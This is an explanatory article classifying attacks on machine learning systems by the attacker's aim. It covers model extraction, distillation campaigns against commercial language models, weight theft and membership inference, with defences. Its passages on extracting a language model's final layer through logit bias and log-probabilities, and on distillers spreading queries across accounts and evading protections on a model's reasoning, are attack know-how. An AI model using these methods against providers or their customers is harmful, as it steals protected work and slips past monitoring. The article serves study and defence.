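# Espionage, sabotage and fraud: classifying attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim

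## The three categories and where they come from

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to screen payments, mail providers to filter spam, and doctors to look for tumours in scans. Like other software, these systems attract attackers, and researchers in a field called adversarial machine learning have studied how the attacks work since about 2004.

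One way to sort attacks on AI systems is by what the attacker wants. In espionage, the attacker wants to learn something secret about the model or its data. In sabotage, the attacker wants to make the system unusable, unreliable or wasteful for its owner. In fraud, the attacker wants to cause a wrong decision and gain from it. Alexander Polyakov, founder of the security company Adversa AI, uses these three categories in *How to attack Machine Learning (Evasion, Poisoning, Inference, Trojans, Backdoors)*, an article on Towards Data Science.

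Attacks differ in more than their aim. Two attackers with the same aim may act on different parts of the system, at different times and with very different knowledge of it. These differences determine what each can do.

### What an attacker can reach

The term "learning system" covers the model, the data, the training code and the interface through which people use the model. A training procedure A takes a dataset D and produces parameters θ, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so θ = A(D). In use, the model takes an input x and returns an output f(x; θ). For a bank that screens payments, x might hold the amount, time, country and merchant of one payment. The output is a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks every payment whose score reaches some threshold t.

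An attacker can interfere with D, A, θ or x, or simply observe the output f(x; θ). Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021) distinguish five corresponding points of attack in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*. Attackers can modify the training data. They can modify the training code, for instance by slipping a changed loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors during training) into an open-source library that other developers install. They can modify the parameters of a finished model, either after a break-in or through a site where developers share models. At the interface, they can alter the inputs the model receives or analyse its responses to infer something about its parameters or training data.

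McGraw (2021), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, divides a generic system more finely, into nine components joined by arrows that show the flow of information. He lists 13 risks for the raw data alone and considers data the most important aspect of machine learning security. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Security and Privacy*, the data that need protecting include the training set, the data that arrive while the model is running, the prompts that users type and the telemetry that the software collects.

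Attackers can strike at the training stage, when developers build the model from data, or at the inference stage, when it answers requests. NIST, the US standards institute, named the same two phases in a 2019 draft on terminology, but called the second one testing. The bank's staff train the model on past payments, each labelled by whether it turned out to be criminal, and inference happens whenever a new payment comes in.

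The stages are not sharply separated. Polyakov points out that most models in commercial use retrain periodically on new data. A social network keeps analysing what its users do, so each user can shift the system a little by behaving differently. Similarly, when a bank refits its model every month, a customer who can only make payments still adds a few lines to the next month's training data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the level of access determines a model's security. White-box access is the worst case for the defender. Mirsky and colleagues think it is unlikely in practice but worth studying, because it gives an upper bound on how well an attacker could do.

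Grey-box access lies between the two, but writers differ on what it includes. For Mirsky and colleagues, a grey-box attacker may know the learning algorithm or the architecture (the layout of the network) but does not have the training data or the parameters. For Polyakov, the attacker may also know some details of the dataset.

Black-box access varies too, and *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a survey, divides it further. Some attackers see only the label the model picks, while others also see its confidence score. Some know how the training data are distributed and can train a local substitute on similar data. Others lack that knowledge, so they query the target and train the substitute on its answers. In the strict version, the attacker works from a large set of inputs and answers taken from the target, and changes inputs to see how the output changes. A success rate for "a black-box attack"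 therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attackers the experimenters assumed. The bank's customers have about as little information as an attacker can have, since they see only whether a payment went through.

### Espionage, sabotage and fraud against one model

None of this settles the aim. The same customer account, with the same poor view of the model, can serve all three purposes.

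A criminal group commits espionage when it makes thousands of small test payments to find the bank's blocking threshold. An attacker commits sabotage when they flood the screening model with harmless payments made to look suspicious, to overwhelm the bank's analysts with false alarms. A thief with a stolen card commits fraud when they split and time a purchase so that the model scores it as ordinary.

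In the notation above, the spy wants to know t, θ or something about D. The fraudster wants an input x′ that carries out the criminal payment and for which f(x′; θ) < t. Sabotage has no single formula, because the saboteur may push the scores of honest payments above t or increase the computation needed to evaluate f.

Both kinds of sabotage appear in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes the flood of false alarms, which makes analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the extra detections. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. An attacker can trigger large numbers of trivial events or actions that need human approval, so that people spend their time approving them. *Denial of AI Service* covers the other kind of sabotage,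 a flood of requests that degrades or shuts down the service. AI systems are easy to overload this way because many depend on expensive specialised hardware, and an attacker can craft inputs that use up a great deal of its capacity on useless work.

In fraud, unlike sabotage, the attacker's profit depends on a particular decision by the model. A thief who attacks a bank's payment screening needs the model to let a specific payment through. A rival who brings down the screening may well profit from the disruption, but that profit doesn't come from any particular decision the model makes.

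The technical meaning of "fraud" is also narrower than the legal one in some ways and wider in others. Swindling a pensioner out of cash is fraud in law but not in the technical sense, because no model produced a decision. Filling a CV with invisible keywords to get a job application past an automated filter is fraud in the technical sense, whether or not a court would agree.

Attackers often combine the categories. The group with the test payments presumably wants to learn the threshold so that it can stay under it later. Polyakov describes this pattern for two attacks on training data. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, and attribute inference recovers some property of the data. Both harm privacy directly and can also serve as reconnaissance for a later attempt to fool the model. Such a campaign is easiest to classify step by step, according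 to the direct aim of each step, so the test payments are espionage and the purchase that follows is fraud.

### Polyakov's scheme and its later history

Polyakov attributes the three categories to his previous article. In this one he lists their names in brackets, without defining them or saying whether he coined the set or adapted it from somebody else. Espionage and sabotage are ordinary security terms for what drives an attacker. Mirsky and colleagues list both among the motives for attacking any organisation, along with theft, ransom, terrorism, fame and revenge.

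The article seems to date from the second half of 2018, because Polyakov counts research papers up to July of that year and expects the total to at least double by the end of the year. He added a link to a newer report in 2021.

He does add a second axis, the stage at which the attack takes place. He classes attacks during training as attacks on the algorithm, and attacks in production (the inference stage) as attacks on the model. In the running text he ties only two techniques to a category by name. One is adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker gets somebody else's model to do the attacker's own computing. He considers this the most realistic case of sabotage. The other, which he places under espionage, is deducing facts about a model or its data from the model's behaviour. He calls these attacks "inference attacks", but the name is unrelated to the inference stage.

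*Attacks on Machine Learning*, a user's post on the blogging platform CSDN that repeats much of Polyakov's wording, includes a table of the full cross-classification.

| Stage | Espionage | Sabotage | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Inference by poisoning | Poisoning, trojans, backdoors | Poisoning |
| Production | Inference attacks | Adversarial reprogramming, false-negative evasion | False-positive evasion |

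Poisoning means changing the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A trojan is similar, but the attacker adds it by retraining a finished model. Evasion means altering an input at inference so that the model misclassifies it.

The least obvious cell is inference by poisoning. Polyakov gives the example of somebody who wants to know how a social network decides that a user is pregnant. They can search for nappies and watch whether advertisements for expectant mothers appear. The searches enter the network's data and change what it does, but their purpose is to learn the rule it uses.

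Poisoning occurs in every cell of the training row. A classification by aim allows this, since the same technique can serve different aims. Someone who finds bad records in a training set therefore knows the technique but not yet the category.

The split of evasion into two kinds works less well. A false positive is a yes where the right answer is no, and a false negative is the reverse, so the error an attacker needs depends on which answer the owner calls positive. At a door that opens for recognised faces, an intruder needs a false positive, which matches the table. At the bank, where positive means suspicious, the thief needs a false negative and the saboteur wants false positives. The CSDN post contradicts its own table, because its list of ways to sabotage a system includes a flood of wrongly classified objects that leaves staff working through false positives. Polyakov's examples of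 false-positive evasion also mix the two aims. One is a person who gets past an access control meant to admit only top management, which is fraud, and the other is an attacker who wants to swamp a system with wrong predictions, which is sabotage. Whether the attacker gains from the wrong decision separates fraud from sabotage more reliably than the direction of the error does.

The post also states an objective for each category but cites no source for them, so they cannot be attributed to Polyakov. Espionage aims to glean insights about the system, for profit or to plan more advanced attacks. Sabotage aims to disable the system's functionality, and fraud aims to make it misclassify. The espionage objective holds up well. The sabotage objective is narrower than the post's own examples. In one, an attacker manipulates a video service into recommending horror films to people who like comedies,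 which makes the service unreliable but doesn't disable it. In another, reprogramming, the owner pays for a stranger's computation, so a usable definition of sabotage must also include waste. The fraud objective is too broad because plenty of sabotage also works through misclassification, but adding the attacker's gain to the objective fixes this.

Polyakov did not always use his three terms. *The History of Adversarial AI*, a 2021 slide deck by Neelou and Polyakov, sorts real incidents by confidentiality, integrity and availability, without using the terms espionage, sabotage or fraud.

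Those three properties are classical terms in computer security. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as authorised, and availability means that the service stays usable. Carnegie Mellon University defines the matching attacks on software in general, in which an attacker may try to access private information, manipulate data or the system's decisions, or take the whole system down. For machine learning, *Hacking AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the three losses as a system leaking information, making mistakes or ceasing to function. The categories classify attacks by what the attacker wants, which may differ from what the owner loses.

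Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review that the UK government published, defines AI security by the three properties. It includes only risks with a malicious and willing attacker, and leaves out bias, reliability and general safety. A classification by aim needs the same restriction. *Cybersecurity for AI Systems* lists several failures that nobody intends, such as distribution shift, where a model performs badly because the data it receives in use differ from the data it learned from. If the bank's model starts blocking honest customers because their shopping habits have changed, the effect may look just like sabotage, but the case falls outside all three categories because there is no attacker and therefore no aim.

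Research papers often classify attacks by the attacker's goal, though usually alongside other criteria. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, characterise attacks by stage, goals and capabilities. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for NIST, add the type of learning method and what the attacker knows. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) starts from the attacker's objectives, then examines how an attacker could meet them in each part of an AI system. Polyakov's grid is coarser, with only two stages and three goals, and he treats access separately.

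### Attacks using AI and attacks against AI

A phrase such as "AI-enabled threat" can mean either a threat that AI makes possible or a threat against a system that contains AI. Mirsky and colleagues call both "offensive AI". In attacks using AI, the adversary uses a model to work faster or more convincingly, for example by imitating a manager's face and voice to trick an employee. In attacks against AI, the adversary exploits weaknesses in the defender's own models. Espionage, sabotage and fraud, as defined above, apply only to attacks against AI.

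Other writers separate attacks on AI systems less sharply from attacks that use them. Girhepuje, Verma and Raina (2024), in *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity*, cover both under the name "offensive AI". *Research and classification of the main types of attacks on artificial intelligence* also combines them. Its abstract introduces an analysis of how people use AI for malicious purposes, but the rest of the abstract is mostly about poisoning and evasion, which are attacks on models.

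Loose wording causes some of the mixing, but it also happens because many attackers use AI to attack AI. As Mirsky and colleagues explain, an attacker without full knowledge of the target can build a surrogate model, devise an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real system, because such attacks often transfer from one model to another. The attacker's model is a tool for attacking the defender's, so writers interested in AI as a tool and writers interested in AI as a target will both include the case.

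Defenders also use machine learning in their own security products. An intruder who wants to enter a company network may have to fool a model that monitors the traffic, which makes an attack against AI one step of an ordinary break-in. Even Mirsky and colleagues, who drew the distinction, include evasion of intrusion detection among the 33 offensive capabilities they asked experts from industry and academia to assess. The experts considered 24 of the 33 a significant threat and ranked evasion of intrusion detection last among those 24. Mirsky and colleagues think this is probably because attackers cannot get at the detector's training data.

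To classify a case, it is enough to know what the attacker is acting on. A criminal who clones a customer's voice and persuades a bank clerk to release money has used AI but deceived a person, so the case belongs to none of the three categories. If the criminal plays the same recording to the bank's automatic voice recognition and gets into the account, the case is fraud, because a learning system has made a wrong decision that benefits the attacker. It would still be fraud if the criminal had hired an impressionist instead of using AI to clone the voice.

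## Espionage on the model: copying parameters and behaviour

If a bank builds a good screening model, its rivals will want it. A spy may want the exact parameters θ, which would let the spy run the same model. A functional copy, which has its own parameters but gives the same or nearly the same answers, may be just as useful. Some spies only want design secrets, such as the model's architecture or size. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) also covers theft of hyperparameters, the settings that lie outside the model and cannot be estimated from the data.

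How closely a functional copy must match the original depends on its use. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish accuracy, where the copy does the task as well as the original, from fidelity, where it gives the same output on every input. A rival bank that wants to catch criminals needs only accuracy, but a thief who wants to know which payments the original will fail to flag needs fidelity, because the copy must make the same mistakes.

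Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or build a working copy of it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this worked on commercial services offered through an API, an interface through which programs send requests. The services charged for each answer, so one motive for extraction was to stop paying. A copy can also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack or learn about the training data.

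### Solving for the parameters

The easiest target is logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions. It multiplies each of the d input features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total z into a score p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·x + β

This function has an inverse, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so an attacker who sees the score p can work out z. Since the attacker chose x, each score gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent equations are enough to solve for them.

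Suppose a model has two features, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The attacker sends three queries.

| Query | Score | z | Score to two decimals | z from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

At (0, 0) both weights are multiplied by zero, so z equals the bias, 0.5. At (1, 0) z is 2.5, the bias plus the first weight, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The last query gives the second weight, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the attacker now has every parameter.

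If the owner rounds the scores to two decimals, the same steps give weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49. The copy's decisions match the original's more closely than its weights do. The original changes its answer where 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, and the copy where 3.99x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, so the two disagree only on inputs in the narrow region between these lines. Rounding causes larger errors in z when the score is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.005 in the score shifts z by about 0.02 when the score is 0.5 but by about 0.07 when it is 0.92, and a score that rounds to 1.00 can't be inverted at all. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing inputs that produce scores near 0.5.

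Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public data sets, as stand-ins for secret ones, and extracted each model with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records costs no more to copy than one trained on a few hundred with the same number of features.

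Neural networks also yield equations, but these are non-linear, so the attacker has to search for an approximate solution. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions, give no such equations, so the attackers used the confidence score to identify the path an input had taken and varied one feature at a time to find where the path changed. With 1,150 queries they recovered an exact description of a credit-scoring tree on the service BigML. They attacked only models in their own accounts.

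The same experiments exposed design secrets. Amazon had documented only part of how its service prepared data and trained models. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details, attempted an extraction based on each guess and checked whether the copy matched the original model. In this way they inferred which kind of regression Amazon was using.

If an owner returns only the decision and withholds the score, as the bank does with its customers, the attacker can still find the boundary between yes and no. They take one payment that passes and one that the bank blocks, try the point halfway between them, and keep halving the interval. With enough points on the boundary, they can work out the weights and bias up to a common scale, which is all they need to predict the decisions. Lowd and Meek had devised an attack of this kind earlier, and in the 2016 tests it took about 2,050 queries on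 average, fifty times as many as equation solving. The attacker can instead train a copy on the answers so far, query the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrain it. This reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. Two thousand queries to a web service cost very little, but two thousand test payments, many of them blocked, would be much harder for a criminal group to hide.

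### What a language model's scores reveal

This kind of equation solving doesn't scale to large language models, which have billions of parameters and accept only text. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless extracted one layer from each of several commercial models using a method that starts from the output.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It condenses the text so far into h numbers, the hidden state g. It then multiplies g by a final matrix W to get l scores called logits, z = Wg, one for each token in the vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

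The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary freely. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every possible set of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an observer would soon notice this. In general the answers lie in a subspace of h dimensions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and collects the answers in a matrix Q, whose rank (the number of independent directions in the data) is h. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extend in each direction, and looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of substantial singular values rose with each new query until it levelled off at 2,048, the true hidden dimension.

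The same calculation recovers W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. An attacker can't determine G from the outputs, because Wg = (WG)(G⁻¹g), so either version of the layer would produce the same scores.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use these features to recover all the scores. They would add a large bias to push four obscure tokens into the top five, compare each with the most likely token, subtract the bias and move on to the next four. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five models available on 1 January 2024.

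| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google have both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper recommends defences such as removing the bias option and refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities.

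The layer is also a small part of the model. In the LLaMA example, it holds 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, because those are non-linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) recovers some information about the next layer down. The hidden states may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the flat subspace around it. The dimension of that surface can reveal a bottleneck below the last layer, which is another design secret but far from a working copy of the model.

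### Copying by training on the answers

A competitor can make a working copy of a language model without solving for its parameters. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The competitor collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, then adjusts the student's parameters until it assigns those answers a high probability in response to the prompts. This requires only the text of the answers, not the scores. Distillation is the retraining attack from 2016 on a vastly larger scale, and it aims at accuracy, since the student doesn't have to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

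Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. It accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes Chinese firms using "third-party routers" to get round access restrictions.

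In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the numbers again and named seven laboratories. The figures below are Anthropic's claims, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

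| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | March to April |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | no figure | no period |

The alleged methods differ. Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its internal reasoning before each answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request, and Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the output. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from a data supplier.

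Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms, including StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They say the firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation is the core of the firms' development strategy.

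A count of exchanges cannot establish that last claim, because it measures how much a laboratory asked, not how much its model improved as a result. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in the matter. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the February accusations to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported.

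The accused firms have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February claims when Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the American government's accusations as groundless and stigmatising, according to unwire.hk. Neither response addresses the specific counts.

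### When the spy is a paying customer

Distillation is an odd kind of espionage, because the provider answers every question willingly and often gets paid for it. But payment does little to settle whether an attack is espionage, since the criminals who probe the bank's threshold also make real payments. Tramèr and colleagues used only ordinary queries and bypassed no access controls, yet still obtained parameters that an owner would have wanted to keep secret.

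It is harder to decide whether the distiller learns a secret at all. The provider chose to show those answers. A student model that picks up a clear way of explaining tax law has learned it from text it was shown, and its parameters are not copied. The counterargument is that the provider sells answers one at a time but withholds the model that produces them, so somebody who collects a hundred million answers to rebuild that model is after what the provider withheld.

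The argument for calling distillation espionage is strongest when the distiller extracts something the provider tries to hide. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Moonshot obtained Claude's reasoning with a technique that evades protections against this. If so, it was espionage even if Moonshot paid for its subscriptions. Training on ordinary answers is a borderline case. Liu notes that most leading providers forbid it in their terms, but that doesn't make the answers secret. Under a classification by aim, it still belongs with espionage when the purpose is to reproduce an undisclosed model. Forwarding Kimi customers' requests to Claude deceives the customers, but it is espionage only if Moonshot keeps the answers to learn from them.

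Critics also accuse the American firms of hypocrisy. Alongside Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) notes that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models. The alleged hypocrisy may affect how much sympathy the complaint deserves, but the classification depends on the distiller's aim.

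### Stealing the stored weights

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, told Mint that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. The weights are a language model's parameters, and literally stealing them yields much more than distillation, which requires paying for a training run and produces an approximation. A thief who copies the file has the exact model and can run it on suitable hardware without any training. The thief also gains white-box access and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

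A thief can steal a model's weights without using its public interface, by breaking into the servers that store or run the model, bribing or impersonating an employee, or being an employee. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identify 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. They define five levels of security by the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They recommend, among other measures, keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs.

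The size of a large model's file makes it somewhat harder to steal over a network. Carlini and colleagues note that developers typically store large models with 4 or 8 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, a model with 500 billion parameters fills 500 gigabytes, and a cap on outgoing traffic would slow the theft or expose it. The cap would not stop an insider who can carry a disk out of the building, and a company cannot remove everyone's access because some staff need the weights for their work.

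An intruder may also steal secrets of a model's design without opening the file that holds its parameters. According to earlier research that Carlini and colleagues cite, an attacker who shares a server with a language model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Defences at the interface

Owners who let strangers query a model can limit what each answer reveals. Rounding the confidence scores barely slows the attack on a logistic regression, while returning only labels means the attack needs about fifty times as many queries. For language models, Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost a tenth as much when an attacker could use both the bias option and the log-probabilities, so a ban on combining them makes the attack more expensive. An attacker can still use the bias option alone, by raising a token's score until the model picks it and inferring the original score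 from the bias required. Adding enough noise to the scores would prevent the attack, but it would also make the model less useful to honest customers. None of these measures affects distillation, which needs only the text that the provider is selling.

Limits on the number of queries fail for a different reason: they can't stop an attack that needs only 41 queries, and a large campaign can spread its requests over many accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account, according to Anthropic figures reported by Infobae. Moonshot's forwarded requests, also by Anthropic's figures, were spread over 5,380 accounts and averaged fewer than six a day per account. A limit low enough to catch those accounts would also catch most paying customers.

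Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and pools of accounts that behave alike. Once a provider suspects distillation, the agencies suggest altering the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or switching the customer to a weaker model without saying so. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

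Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Even a cut of that size might leave them with a lot of data. If the Alibaba campaign had lost 90% of its exchanges, it would still have had about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three laboratories together in February. Distillers can also move to an easier target. According to Anthropic's account in Infobae, Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, when the model's defences proved too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

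A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner plants in a model's answers, such as a slight preference for certain words. A student model trained on enough of these answers may acquire the same pattern, which gives the owner evidence of copying, but only after the copy has been made. A distiller who expects a watermark can paraphrase the answers before training on them, which may weaken or remove the pattern.

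Access control at the interface means checking who customers are and where they are located. The agencies want stricter identity checks, but they also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information, which could expose a campaign that looks harmless to each of them separately. This would help less against a laboratory that buys other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. Those conversations may come from ordinary customers, and the laboratory can train on them without querying the model itself.

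## Espionage on the data: what a model reveals about its training set

A model can also reveal information about its training data. An outsider without access to the bank's files may still learn something about its customers' past payments from the screening model's answers. Because training fits the model to the records in D, the model usually matches them slightly better than similar records from outside D. Many attacks on training data rely on detecting this difference.

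The attacks reveal very different amounts of information. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls this the most general form of data leakage, and ranks attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks because they recover part or all of a record. Revealing membership alone can still do harm. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, give the example of a model trained on records of loan defaults. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in that training set also learns that the neighbour failed to repay a loan.

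### Testing for a single record

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on medical data sets, and Shokri and colleagues extended it to machine learning models in 2017. The simplest version uses the loss, which for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the records in D, so the attacker guesses that any record with a low loss is a member of D.

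Guessing from a low loss that a record was in the training data often goes wrong, because some records are easy to predict. A weekly supermarket payment gets a low loss whether or not the bank trained on it, while a first purchase from a foreign jeweller may get a low loss only if it was in the training data. The attacker therefore needs to know what loss to expect for each record with and without training on it.

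In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues estimate this by training their own models. Their likelihood-ratio attack tests a record x with label y in five steps.

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains a number of comparison models, or shadow models. Half of them train on sets that include the record and half on sets that leave it out.
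2. The attacker queries every shadow model on x, notes the probability p of the label y, and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The same formula recovers z from the score of a logistic regression. Here its purpose is to spread the values out so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. For each half, the attacker computes the mean and variance of φ, which gives one bell curve for models trained with the record and another for models trained without it.
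4. The attacker queries the target model on x, obtains φ_obs, and divides its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second: Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out).
5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was a member.

Suppose the bank's model gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 for both the jeweller and the supermarket, so φ_obs is about 3.5 for each. The other numbers below are invented, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1.

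| Payment | Mean φ with the record | Mean φ without it | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign jeweller | 4.0 | 1.0 | about 19 |
| Weekly supermarket | 4.0 | 3.8 | about 0.9 |

The jeweller's payment was probably in the training set, because the model's answer is 19 times as likely if the bank trained on that payment as if it did not. The same answer about the supermarket payment is almost no evidence that the bank trained on it.

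The attacker can test many records with one set of shadow models if each record is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. Their smaller image models took six minutes each to train, so a full set would take about 26 hours on one machine. Another version of the attack needs less computation and performs only slightly worse. It uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare before choosing a target.

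The attack needs the model's confidence score, so the bank's customers could not run it in this form. Knowing the model's parameters θ adds little. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones because the loss is the best single predictor of membership.

### Why false positives matter so much

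A membership test has a true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags. Because most candidates are usually not members, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a spy has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 are members. A test with a 2% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 20 of the members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only about 17% of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate were 1%, there would be 990 false alarms and about 2% of the flags would be correct.

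Average accuracy hides this problem. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss test on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The test was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but that accuracy came from recognising non-members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the test treats as the strongest candidates for membership, it was right only 48% of the time.

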